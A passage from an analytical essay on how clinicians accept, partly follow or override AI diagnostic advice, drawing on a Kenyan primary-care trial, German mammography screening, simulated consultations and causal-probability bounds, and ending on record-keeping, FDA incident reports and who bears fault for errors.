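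At the start of the study, clinicians who could see the alerts left 35–40% of visits in red, about the same as clinicians who couldn't. Penda then made the software faster, coached the clinicians, and showed each of them how their rate compared with their colleagues'. Their rate fell to about 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at about 40%. In many of the earlier red visits, therefore, the clinician probably didn't firmly disagree with the alert. Some of the later agreement may not have been firm either, because clinicians who know their employer is ranking them have a reason to clear a red alert even if they disagree with it.

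Clinicians can also follow part of an alert and override the rest. If it recommends a blood test and a different antibiotic, a clinician might order the test but keep the current prescription. Following only part of the alert was the most common response in the largest trial so far.

### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested the assistant in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant. Clinical officers are non-physicians with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care.

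The assistant used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to automatically check what the clinical officer had typed. Clinical officers could accept, change or ignore its suggestions. Six Kenyan family physicians later reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice, checked how far the clinical officer had followed it, and judged whether that response was justified. The table arranges the counts from the trial's flow chart.

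| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| **All alerts** | **195** | **573** | **232** | **1,000** |
| Response judged unjustified | 15 | 487 | 214 | 716 |

The panel considered 91.8% of the advice safe and appropriate but 71.6% of the responses unjustified. Clinical officers had still followed part of the advice in 487 (68%) of the 716 unjustified responses. They had refused it outright in 214 (30%) and followed it completely in the other 15.

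The panel accepted only 86 of 573 partial responses. Its verdicts don't show what the clinical officers left out. An officer who acted on the urgent part of an alert and skipped a minor suggestion could get the same verdict as one who did the reverse.

The refusals are closer to what we mean by an override. The advice was safe and appropriate in 206 of the 232 refusals. The panel considered only 18 of the 232 justified, so it considered at least 188 of those 206 unjustified. Even these may not all be mistaken overrides, because the panel judged whether the advice was appropriate, not whether the clinical officer's diagnosis was wrong. In the 2025 study, which used an almost identical tool, missing vital signs were enough to trigger a red alert. An alert to record a patient's temperature can be appropriate even when the diagnosis is right. The panel also worked from written records, so it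 could have missed a good reason for refusing that the clinical officer never typed.

Clinical officers showed some ability to recognise bad advice. They refused 40% of the unsafe alerts, compared with 22% of the safe ones. But they completely followed 21% of the unsafe alerts, about the same as for safe alerts (20%). There were only 42 unsafe alerts, so these percentages are rough.

The results were less reassuring for an older version of the assistant, which clinicians had to press a button to consult. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by many of the same researchers, reviewed 1,469 records from its use in 2024. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of them. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records, and 67 of those recommendations, more than half, still appeared in the final notes, though some may have matched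 what the clinicians already planned to do.

### Why ignored advice did no measurable harm

The main outcome of the 2026 trial was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officers had the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinical officers didn't.

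After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic, for example, had 585 patients in the comparison group and only 90 in the assistant group. The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, so the result is compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or a small harm.

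The trial does not show that the unjustified responses were harmless, because it compared clinical officers who had the assistant with those who didn't, not patients whose alerts were heeded with patients whose alerts were ignored. A clinical officer who refuses good advice usually gives the patient the same care that the patient would have received without the assistant. The patient misses the benefit of the advice, and in this trial that would appear as a smaller advantage for the assistant, not as more treatment failures than in the comparison group.

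Ignoring alerts could also cause harm that is too small to detect. Suppose clinical officers left a red alert unresolved in 20% of visits, as they did by the end of the 2025 study, and heeding it would have prevented one treatment failure in every 200 of those visits. Ignored alerts would then account for about five of the 102 failures. Chance could easily move the total by ten in either direction.

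Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, estimates in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Alastair Denniston, another author, notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with illnesses that clear up with little treatment, so many of the patients would have recovered whatever the clinical officer did. But a missed case of diabetes or high blood pressure might do no visible damage within 14 days.

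Patients' behaviour can also hide errors. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients who want an antibiotic may be content to get one they don't need. If a clinical officer overrides an alert against an antibiotic and the patient goes home satisfied, the override may look like a success when the outcome is based partly on return visits.

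The assistant did improve the notes. In the 2,000 visits the panel reviewed, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the assistant. The 2025 study found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it, and likewise no significant difference in how patients felt afterwards. Both studies suggest that the assistant improved clinicians' decisions even though they did not use much of its advice. Ignored alerts seem to have caused serious harm rarely, if at all. Reviewers of the trial's 33 hospitalisations and deaths, across both groups, judged that the clinical officers had managed those patients appropriately.

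### Why clinicians override

False alarms are the most familiar reason clinicians override the system. Clinicians who see too many alerts start to dismiss them with less thought, which is known as alert fatigue. *Improving Provider Adoption With Adaptive Clinical Decision Support Surveillance* cites research in which a clinician received an average of 56 alerts a day and spent 49 minutes on them. It also cites override rates of 49–96% for drug-safety alerts.

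A high override rate can be appropriate when many alerts are needless. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* describes overriding as the factor most often blamed when prescribing alerts fail to prevent harm from drugs. But if 90% of a hospital's alerts are needless, its doctors should override about 90% of them, and the fault lies with the alerts. They may then dismiss some of the necessary alerts out of habit.

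Penda's developers ran into this problem while testing their assistant. An early version raised a red alert whenever the patient's history was incomplete. The requests for more detail were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required far longer notes than anyone at the clinics wrote, so the developers relaxed the threshold. Another early fault was that when a clinician dismissed a red alert, the software checked the next part of the record while it was still half-written and raised another red alert.

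Good advice can also come too late. The developers first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. A clinician who gets an alert this late may agree with it but leave the decision unchanged, and the record will look like an override.

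Overriding an alert is sensible when it doesn't fit the circumstances. The clinician may have information the software lacks, having examined the patient and knowing which drugs the clinic stocks, while the software has only what someone has typed. Several clinicians in the 2025 study complained about alerts that didn't fit. One reported red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. In that case the software had the information but apparently gave it too little weight.

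Clinicians may come to distrust a system whose advice is correct but not useful. Vyonne Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, told reporters that she found the assistant's recommendations helpful about half the time, although they were seldom wrong. A clinician with that experience has limited reason to read every word of the advice.

The two possible mistakes also don't seem equally bad to a clinician. Emergency physicians who suspect a pulmonary embolism can use a scoring rule to decide whether the patient needs a CT scan. According to *Usability Testing of a Complex Clinical Decision Support Tool*, they often overestimate the risk and order needless tests, partly because there is so little tolerance for missing an embolism. The paper reports that 80–90% of these investigations find no embolism. Scanning against the rule's advice exposes the patient to radiation and expense, but if a physician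 follows the rule and misses an embolism, the patient may die.

### Clinicians with AI and AI alone

If clinicians often override good advice, giving them a better system may achieve little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported a result that seems consistent with this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

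The gap between 76% and 92% doesn't measure mistaken overrides, though, because the trial's scores don't show how often GPT-4 gave a physician the right diagnosis and the physician rejected it. A physician can only override advice after receiving it, and these physicians had to decide for themselves what to ask. Goh and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have performed better alone because the researchers used a prompt they had refined in advance. The scoring also gave points for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis and for proposing next steps, which a physician with ten minutes per case may skip but a language model can do without tiring. GPT-4's score came from only three attempts at the cases, and the estimate of its lead over physicians working without it ranged from 2 to 30 percentage points.

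Later trials have been more encouraging. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI help and 65% without it. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who read GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning also did better than those without help. The 2024 result is therefore better evidence about the effect of giving physicians a chatbot without further guidance than about what they can gain from AI advice in general.

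Reviews that pool many studies also find gains, mostly modest ones:

| Review | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer imaging, 23 studies | 66% | 79% | 82% | 87% |
| Skin cancer, 10 studies | 74.8% | 81.1% | 81.5% | 86.1% |

The first row comes from *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, in which the overall difference was not statistically significant. The second comes from *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*. In both, clinicians with AI still missed about a fifth of the cancers. These totals include mistaken overrides, shared errors and mistaken acceptances, so they don't show how many of the missed cancers the AI had flagged. In the skin cancer review, clinicians' sensitivity varied more from study to study with AI than without it, possibly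 because clinicians differ in how they use advice as well as in how well they diagnose.

### Dismissed warnings that nobody tests

Mistaken overrides are hard to count because there is often no test afterward to show whether the clinician or the system was right. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) provides unusually clear numbers. The study, known as PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used software with a feature called the safety net. The radiologist first read the mammogram with no suspicious areas marked. If the radiologist judged it normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software displayed an alert, marked the area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

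The software displayed this prompt for 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. In those 204 cases, about one in five of the accepted prompts, the diagnosis confirmed that accepting the prompt was correct. They make up 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group.

Radiologists did not accept the other 1,156 prompts, and the safety net results count cancers only among the prompts they accepted. If cancer had been as common among the rest, radiologists would have dismissed about 219 cancers. It was surely less common, since they had looked at each marked area and presumably accepted the prompts that worried them most. At a tenth of the rate, they would have dismissed about 22. Most women whose prompts were not accepted would have had no further tests, so the true number could be learned only from cancers diagnosed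 later.

Another 1,726 examinations met the criteria for a prompt, but the software didn't display one, presumably because the radiologist who read the image as normal wasn't using the AI viewer. Someone who compared the software's output with the final reports without knowing whether a prompt had appeared might count these as overrides too.

Overrides in the other direction test themselves. The software labelled 154,891 examinations in the AI group as normal. In 8,032 of these, at least one radiologist was suspicious enough to send the case to a group discussion, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. The recalled women had further examinations, so the study could count both the 20 correct decisions to go against the label and the much larger number of recalls that found nothing. (Some of these radiologists may not have seen the label.)

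Scans for pulmonary embolism follow the same pattern. *Comparing 'clinical hunch' against clinical decision support systems* reviewed 1,566 emergency patients who had a CT scan for a suspected embolism, and retrospectively applied several decision rules. One of these, PERC, is meant to identify patients who don't need testing. It would have excluded 145 patients, 9 of whom had an embolism. Physicians had mentioned a decision rule in only 5% of the records, so most of these scans weren't deliberate overrides. But if the physicians had overridden PERC and scanned all 145, they would have been right about 9 patients and ordered 136 scans that found no embolism. PERC is intended only for patients whom the physician already considers low-risk, so some of the 9 may not have been suitable for it.

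We know about those 9 because every patient in the study had a scan. But a patient whose physician overrides advice to scan may never have one. Clinicians usually order a test when they override reassurance but not when they override a warning, so researchers can count the resulting unnecessary tests much more easily than the missed diseases.

This can badly distort an audit. Suppose clinicians dismiss 1,000 warnings, of which 50 were right, so the true rate of mistaken overrides is 5%. Half of those 50 patients get worse and have the test later, and so do 50 of the other 950 for unrelated reasons. The hospital now knows of 25 mistaken overrides. If it assumes that every untested dismissal was correct, it will calculate a rate of 2.5%, half the true rate. If it counts only the 75 patients who had the test, it will calculate 33%, more than six times the true rate.

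Testing a random sample of the patients whose warnings were dismissed, or following all of them for long enough, would give a fair estimate of how many dismissals were wrong. Expert review, as in the Kenyan trial, is cheaper, but the experts can only give an opinion based on the record. Without any of these methods, the count of wrong dismissals depends on which patients happen to come back.

Njeri's account of one visit shows how easily a mistaken override could escape notice. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. She received a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Clinicians can leave yellow alerts unopened, and Njeri says the boy would have gone home if she had done that. The records would probably have shown an ordinary cold and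 an unread minor alert. If a doctor had found the defect months later, someone would have had to review that visit to learn that the assistant had issued an alert about his heart.

### Where the error began

When an override is correct, the system usually made the mistake, but the cause can also be an incomplete note, as in a mistaken acceptance. If a clinician hasn't recorded that a patient can't keep tablets down, an alert against injections may be reasonable given the record but wrong for the patient. A vendor who counted that alert as a model failure would look for the fault in the model when it was in the note.

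When a clinician mistakenly overrides the system, the error starts with the clinician's first diagnosis, though the system's earlier false alarms may have contributed to the clinician's decision to keep it. More training in diagnosis might have prevented the first mistake, and fewer false alarms might have helped the clinician correct it.

An error has the same origin whether the clinician misses an alert or dismisses it, but the reason it goes uncorrected differs. If the clinician caring for the infant in Nairobi never saw the red alerts, that clinician made no decision about them. The failure to give oxygen would still have begun with the clinician's assessment, but it would have gone uncorrected because of the software's display. If the clinician saw the alerts and dismissed them, the display played no part. The record that could have shown which of these happened did not yet exist.

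When a clinician follows only part of the system's advice, attributing an error requires assessing the response to each part separately. A clinician who accepts a correct diagnosis but ignores the recommended treatment has made no diagnostic error, and any mistake in the treatment is the clinician's own. A clinician who follows the harmful part of an alert and ignores the useful part repeats the system's mistake and adds a mistaken override. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers partly followed 16 unsafe alerts, and whether the system's mistake reached the patient depends on which part they followed.

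When a clinician dismisses a warning and no one checks whether it was correct, there may have been no error. A German radiologist who rejected a safety-net prompt may have missed a cancer or spared a healthy woman a needless recall. Until a later examination establishes which happened, the record contains only a disagreement between the radiologist and the software.

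## How to tell whether the advice caused the error

A later test can show that a diagnosis was wrong, but it can't show whether the system's advice caused the error. The usual way to find out is to ask whether the final diagnosis would have been right if the clinician hadn't seen the advice (a counterfactual test).

If a clinician mistakenly accepts the system's advice and abandons a correct diagnosis, the advice caused the error, because the clinician would presumably have kept that diagnosis without the advice. If a clinician mistakenly overrides the system's warning, the warning didn't cause the error, because the diagnosis would have been just as wrong without the warning, and following it would have prevented the error.

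When a clinician abandons a correct diagnosis that matched the system's advice, the advice usually didn't cause the error, unless the system's poor explanation prompted the change.

Whether a shared error also fails the test depends on what the system is compared with. Compared with no system, the advice looks harmless, because the clinician had already made the mistake and the system only repeated it. But if the system had been right, the clinician might have corrected the diagnosis, as those in the melanoma study did in 55% of such decisions, so a better system might have prevented the error. To find out whether using this system left the patient worse off, we need the comparison with no system.

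### A shared error that the advice caused

Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain. The physician thinks she has strained a muscle but isn't certain, so he plans a CT scan to rule out a pulmonary embolism. Before ordering it, he enters the case into a language model, which also returns muscle strain as the diagnosis. He decides not to order the scan and sends her home, but she has an embolism.

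The first diagnosis, the advice and the final diagnosis were all muscle strain, so this is a shared error. But the advice still caused the error, because without it the physician would have ordered the scan, which would probably have shown the clot.

If the physician had never considered a scan, the patient would have gone home with the same wrong diagnosis whether or not the physician consulted the model. The three diagnoses would be identical, and only the physician's plan would be different. A hospital that wants to distinguish these situations has to record what the clinician planned to do next as well as the clinician's diagnosis.

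Now suppose 100 patients have an embolism, but their physicians diagnose muscle strain and the model gives the same diagnosis. Without the model, the physicians would still scan 20 of them and find the clot each time, leaving 80 errors. If the model's agreement leads them to skip 10 of those scans, there are 90 errors, and the model caused 10 of them. A researcher who counted only changed diagnoses would attribute none of the errors to the model. The 131 shared errors in the melanoma study don't show how often this happens, because the clinicians were judging images on a screen and had no further test to cancel.

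### When nobody recorded a first diagnosis

In a live consultation, advice may arrive before the clinician has settled on a diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a trial in which 13 family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In 140 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, which it kept updating. In the other 120, the assistant also listened and produced suggestions, but the physician never saw them.

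The researchers chose difficult cases, and the assistant's main suggestion was wrong in more than a third of them. At the end of each consultation, the physician submitted a list of up to three diagnoses. The table shows how often the diagnosis at the top of that list matched the assistant's wrong suggestion.

| Assistant's suggestion | Consultations with wrong advice | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
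| Displayed | 51 | 29 | 56.9% |
| Hidden | 47 | 19 | 40.4% |

The hidden suggestions make the trial unusually informative. Physicians can't follow advice they never see, so in those 19 matches the physician and the assistant must have made the same mistake separately. If the physicians who saw the wrong suggestions had matched them at the same rate, about 21 of their 51 diagnoses would have matched anyway. That leaves about 8 of the 29 matches as the excess that goes with displaying the advice. As a share of the 29, the excess is

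1 − 40.4/56.9 ≈ 29%

After statistical adjustment, the odds of a match were 2.08 times as high when the suggestion was on the screen. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.89 to 5.19, so the results are compatible with either no effect or a large one.

The 51 and 47 consultations may also not be strictly comparable. The assistant based its suggestions on the conversation, and a physician who sees a suggestion may ask different questions, so showing physicians the suggestions may have affected whether the advice was wrong. Dividing by all the consultations in each group avoids this problem and gives 29 of 140 (20.7%) and 19 of 120 (15.8%). The excess share is then 24%, or about 7 of the 29, so the problem doesn't seem to change the estimate much.

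Displaying the suggestions seems to have drawn physicians towards right and wrong ones about equally. When the assistant was right, physicians' top diagnoses matched its suggestion in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) with the suggestion displayed and 47 of 73 (64%) with it hidden. By the same arithmetic, displaying the suggestions added about 16 matches with right ones and 8 with wrong ones.

Nobody can tell which 8 of the 29 errors the advice caused. In all 29, the screen showed a wrong diagnosis and the physician listed it first, and nothing distinguishes the physicians who would have reached that diagnosis alone from those who wouldn't have. Similarly, when a chemical raises the number of cancers in a town, epidemiologists can estimate the number of extra cases but can't tell which patients the chemical made ill.

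### The probability that advice caused a particular error

Someone investigating one of the 29 errors would want to know the probability that the physician would have avoided it without the advice. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) call this the "probability of necessity", the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without an exposure, given that both occurred. Here, that probability is at least 29%.

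The reason is that the excess of 8 is a net figure. Displaying a wrong diagnosis may also prevent some errors, since a physician leaning towards that diagnosis might read the assistant's short rationale and notice that it doesn't fit the patient. If the display prevented some matches, it must have caused more than 8 others for the net figure to be 8. The table shows the two extremes for 100 consultations with wrong advice.

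| What the physician would do | Display prevents no matches | Display prevents as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Match the wrong advice either way | 40 | 0 |
| Match it only if displayed | 17 | 57 |
| Match it only if hidden | 0 | 40 |
| Never match it | 43 | 3 |
| Share of displayed matches that the display caused | 29% | 100% |

Both columns agree with the trial, in which about 57% of physicians matched the advice when they saw it and 40% when they didn't. (The 29% comes from the unrounded figures.) If p is the rate of matches with the advice displayed and h the rate with it hidden, Tian and Pearl's bounds for a randomised comparison are

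(p − h) / p ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p, 1 − h) / p

with zero as the lower bound if h is larger than p. The lower bound is exact if displaying the advice never prevents a match, an assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. The upper bound requires something very implausible, which is that the display would have steered away every physician who was going to make the error alone. If it prevented 5 matches per 100 consultations, the probability would be about 38%. The truth is probably nearer to 29% than to 100%, but the trial can't settle it, because no physician had the same consultation both with and without the display.

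The minimum probability that wrong advice caused an error is much higher for errors that clinicians rarely make alone. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, this minimum is 86–91% for missed cancers (3% alone, 21–33% with the wrong label), but only 36–41% for needless scans (51% alone, 80–86% with the wrong label). The first range rests on very few readings, but the contrast can guide investigators. If most clinicians would have made the same mistake unaided, investigators will find it hard to show that the advice caused it.

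Tian and Pearl point out that courts have often looked for a doubling of risk, which puts the lower bound at 50%. In the simulated consultations, displaying the advice multiplied the rate of matches by only 1.4.

All of this assumes that chance decided who saw the advice. In practice, clinicians may open a system mainly when they are unsure. Suppose a system is wrong about 1,000 patients. Clinicians look at its advice for 500 of them and misdiagnose 300 of those patients. They misdiagnose 100 of the other 500. The error rates are 60% and 20%, which suggests an excess share of 67%. But suppose a trial shows that clinicians would misdiagnose 350 of the 1,000 if nobody saw the advice. The group whose clinicians didn't look accounts for 100 of those errors, so the other 250 are in the group whose clinicians did. Looking at the advice therefore raised that group's errors from 250 to 300, an excess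 share of 17%. Tian and Pearl give the general form of this correction, which requires both routine records and an experiment.

Their formulas also treat the outcome as a yes-or-no event. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) extends the bounds to causes and outcomes with more than two values. For ordered outcomes, such as a radiologist's rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks, *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) gives separate bounds on the chance that the outcome would have been different and the chance that it would have been one particular alternative. An investigator may need both, because a radiologist who gave a wrong rating on bad advice might have given a different wrong rating without it.

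### Why a recorded first diagnosis is not enough

A recorded first diagnosis removes much of this uncertainty. If the clinician wrote down the right diagnosis and then switched to the system's wrong one, we know the clinician didn't start with the same mistake. But clinicians sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason, so the advice may not have caused the switch.

The melanoma study gives a rough idea of how often this happens, because clinicians read each image twice, at least two weeks apart. According to Wies and colleagues' counts, clinicians abandoned a correct first diagnosis in 58 of the 853 decisions where the system agreed with it (6.8%) and in 64 of the 146 where the system contradicted it (43.8%).

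Suppose that clinicians would also have left 6.8% of the contradicted diagnoses without any advice. Subtracting the two rates gives the effect of the contradiction:

43.8% − 6.8% = 37.0%, and 37.0% of 146 ≈ 54

On that assumption, the advice caused about 54 of the 64 mistaken acceptances (84%), and the other 10 would have happened anyway. The same correction applies to the correct acceptances. Clinicians abandoned a wrong diagnosis in 199 of 359 decisions when the system correctly contradicted it, but they also did so in 19 of 150 (12.7%) when the system gave the same wrong diagnosis. At that rate, about 45 of the 199 correct acceptances might have occurred without the advice.

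The assumption is doubtful because the contradicted cases were probably harder. Clinicians' first diagnoses were right in 70% of the decisions where the system was right, but only 49% of those where it was wrong. On a hard image, a right answer is more likely to be a lucky guess that the clinician won't repeat two weeks later. If clinicians would have abandoned 20% of the contradicted diagnoses without the advice, it caused only about 35 of the 64 errors. In the extreme case where every diagnosis was a fresh guess with a 49% chance of being right, clinicians would have abandoned 51% of their right answers without any advice, more than they actually did. Their diagnoses were surely more consistent than that, but nobody measured how consistent they were.

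Even for the easier images, the rate without advice may be higher or lower than 6.8%. It would be higher if the system's agreement kept some clinicians from changing their minds, and lower if poor explanations prompted some of the 58 changes, as Wies and colleagues suspect. Researchers could measure the rate directly by having some clinicians read the same images twice, both times without advice.

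Advice on earlier patients may also influence a clinician's first diagnosis of the next one. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, lay participants diagnosed a series of fictitious patients, each time before and after seeing a system's advice. One version of the system had learned from data with too many dengue cases. The researchers noticed that repeated advice could influence the answers participants gave before seeing the advice on the next patient. If this also happens to clinicians, the diagnosis they record before seeing the advice already reflects some of the system's influence, so comparing it with their final diagnosis underestimates the system's total effect.

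### What each kind of study can identify

The simulated consultations had a comparison group but no first diagnoses. The melanoma study had first diagnoses, but no group read the images twice without advice. A study with both features would identify more than a study with only one.

| What researchers record or arrange | What they can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and final diagnosis only | How often the two match | Whether clinicians would have made the same diagnosis alone |
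| Advice displayed or hidden at random | The excess share of errors, and bounds on the probability of necessity | Which errors the advice caused |
| Diagnosis before and after advice | Which of the eight cases each decision belongs to | Whether clinicians would have changed their answers anyway |
| Diagnosis before and after, with advice displayed or hidden at random | How far advice changes the rate at which clinicians leave right and wrong diagnoses | What caused any single change |

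Even the last design gives only a probability that the advice caused the error in a particular patient's case, but the range can be much narrower. If 6.8% is the right background rate in the melanoma study, that probability is between 84% and 100% when a clinician switched from a right diagnosis to the system's wrong one. In the simulated consultations, the range was 29% to 100%.

Researchers' definitions of over-reliance can hide these differences. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used a "traditional" definition, which counts every final decision that repeats the system's mistake, even if the person had already made that decision alone. In the melanoma study, this definition would give 195 cases of over-reliance (131 shared errors and 64 mistaken acceptances), although clinicians changed a right diagnosis to the system's wrong one in only 64 of them.

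### What a record needs to contain

A hospital can't repeat a consultation without the advice, so anyone investigating an error depends on what the clinician and the software recorded at the time. The most important thing to record is the clinician's first diagnosis, preferably with their confidence in it and any test they were planning. Without a record of the planned test, nobody could discover that the physician in the thought experiment had dropped a scan.

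The record also has to show the advice as it appeared on the screen, and when it appeared. The output stored in the software isn't a reliable substitute, since the software may never have displayed it, as sometimes happened in the German mammography study. An alert that appeared after the patient had left can't have caused the diagnosis, even if the two agree.

The software may also have changed since the error. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received software updates. An investigator who runs an old case through the current version may get a different answer from the one the clinician saw, so the record should include the version number.

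Clinicians should record a short reason for accepting or rejecting the advice, which would help distinguish those who disagreed with an alert from those who never read it. They should do this when they make the decision, because people who know how a case ended may explain their choices differently. The final item is the result of a later test or follow-up. The hospital has to seek these results for a representative sample of cases, including those where the clinician dismissed a warning.

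Software can automatically log what it displayed, its version and the times, but recording first diagnoses and reasons takes clinicians' time. Asking for them in a random sample of visits would be more realistic than asking every time. Keeping records may also change clinicians' decisions, as it seemed to do slightly in Bernstein's experiment.

### What incident reports leave out

Regulators collect reports of harm and malfunctions involving medical devices, but these rarely contain the information needed to apply the counterfactual test. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the system's maker added AI in 2021, and has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. The system's current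 owner replied that the reports show only that it was in use when something went wrong. The increase is a reason to investigate, but to establish that AI was the cause, an investigator would need to know how many operations used the system before and after the change, and how often similar injuries occurred without it.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined 943 reports about AI devices in the FDA's database from 2010 to 2023. None gave the location of the event, 32% lacked its date (compared with 21.9% for devices in general) and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation (compared with 12.7%). More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices. That doesn't show that those devices were especially dangerous, because the database doesn't record how often people use each one, and some manufacturers may be more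 diligent about reporting.

The FDA files each report under malfunction, injury or death, and a researcher who counts these categories without reading the narratives may wrongly blame the device. Babic and colleagues found two reports filed as deaths, but in both the family had reported that the device wasn't involved. They also describe a patient whose heart analysis came back negative in 2019 and who later developed serious chest pain. The result was a false negative, and the report went into the database as an injury. The manufacturer investigated and attributed the error to an analyst, not to the software.

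More detailed codes exist, but they describe what went wrong with the device. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted reports into 27 top-level categories of device problem, one of which covers software. Babic and colleagues point out that the database doesn't track analysts' or technicians' errors, or how people and the software interact. Nobody can learn whether a clinician had reached a diagnosis before seeing the output unless the reporter mentions it.

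Some of these gaps are not specific to AI. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study of 6,308 summary reports on medical devices of all kinds, which together covered 159,503 adverse events. In 57% of the reports, the manufacturer had identified no problem with the device or its use.

Diagnostic software usually harms patients indirectly, through a clinician's decision. In a plan for a review of reports on AI devices, Kale (2024) expected such harms to be particularly under-reported. An individual mistake may also not look like a malfunction. If software gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still have been sound, and only results from many patients can show whether it was. Clinicians who find a tool unhelpful may ignore it, and Babic and colleagues note that nobody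 then has much reason to file a report.

Reports seldom include errors that clinicians catch. *From model failure to system harm* cites a set of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which 16% described actual harm and only 4% described near misses. A correct override is a kind of near miss, so these reports can't show how often clinicians stop the software's mistakes from reaching patients.

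Outside the United States, researchers may have trouble even finding the relevant reports. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20 regulatory databases and found that most didn't mark which devices used AI. To find reports about AI devices, they had to start with products they already knew and search for others with similar product codes.

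## When the error is someone's fault

A wrong diagnosis may be no one's fault, even if an investigator can show that wrong advice caused it. Fault depends on what people knew, or should have found out, when they acted. A physician who takes a careful history and orders the right tests is not at fault for missing a clot too small for the scan to show. A physician who guesses muscle strain without examining the patient is at fault even if the guess is correct.

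### The argument from the last word

With decision support, the developer and the hospital may also have fallen short of a duty. Many people nevertheless hold the clinician responsible for every wrong diagnosis, and their argument has three premises:

1. The clinician has the last word on the diagnosis.
2. Whoever has the last word can check the system's advice.
3. Whoever can check the advice answers for the result.

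The first premise is usually true today. In England, for example, National Health Service guidance requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* went straight from this premise to the conclusion, saying that if a psychiatrist trusts a machine and the patient dies by suicide, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". But the psychiatrist in this example "sits back" and leaves the judgement to the machine. A psychiatrist who questioned the machine's answer and was still wrong might not be at fault.

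*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a review article, states the second premise outright. It describes clinicians who use assistive tools as "fully capable of independent assessment", and therefore liable even for errors that the AI generated. But a clinician with the last word may be able to "check" the advice only in the sense that they can reject it, and have no way to find out whether it is right.

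Suppose a system gives a feverish patient a 70% chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but the physician suspects an ordinary virus. A blood culture might help, but it usually takes a day or more, and a patient with sepsis can't wait that long for antibiotics. The system's score combines dozens of measurements in a way that nobody at the bedside can retrace. The physician therefore has to accept or reject the score before being able to check it.

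Heavy workloads have a similar effect. The clinicians mentioned earlier who received 56 alerts a day spent 49 minutes on them, or about 52 seconds per alert. That may be enough time to confirm an allergy but not to reconsider a diagnosis.

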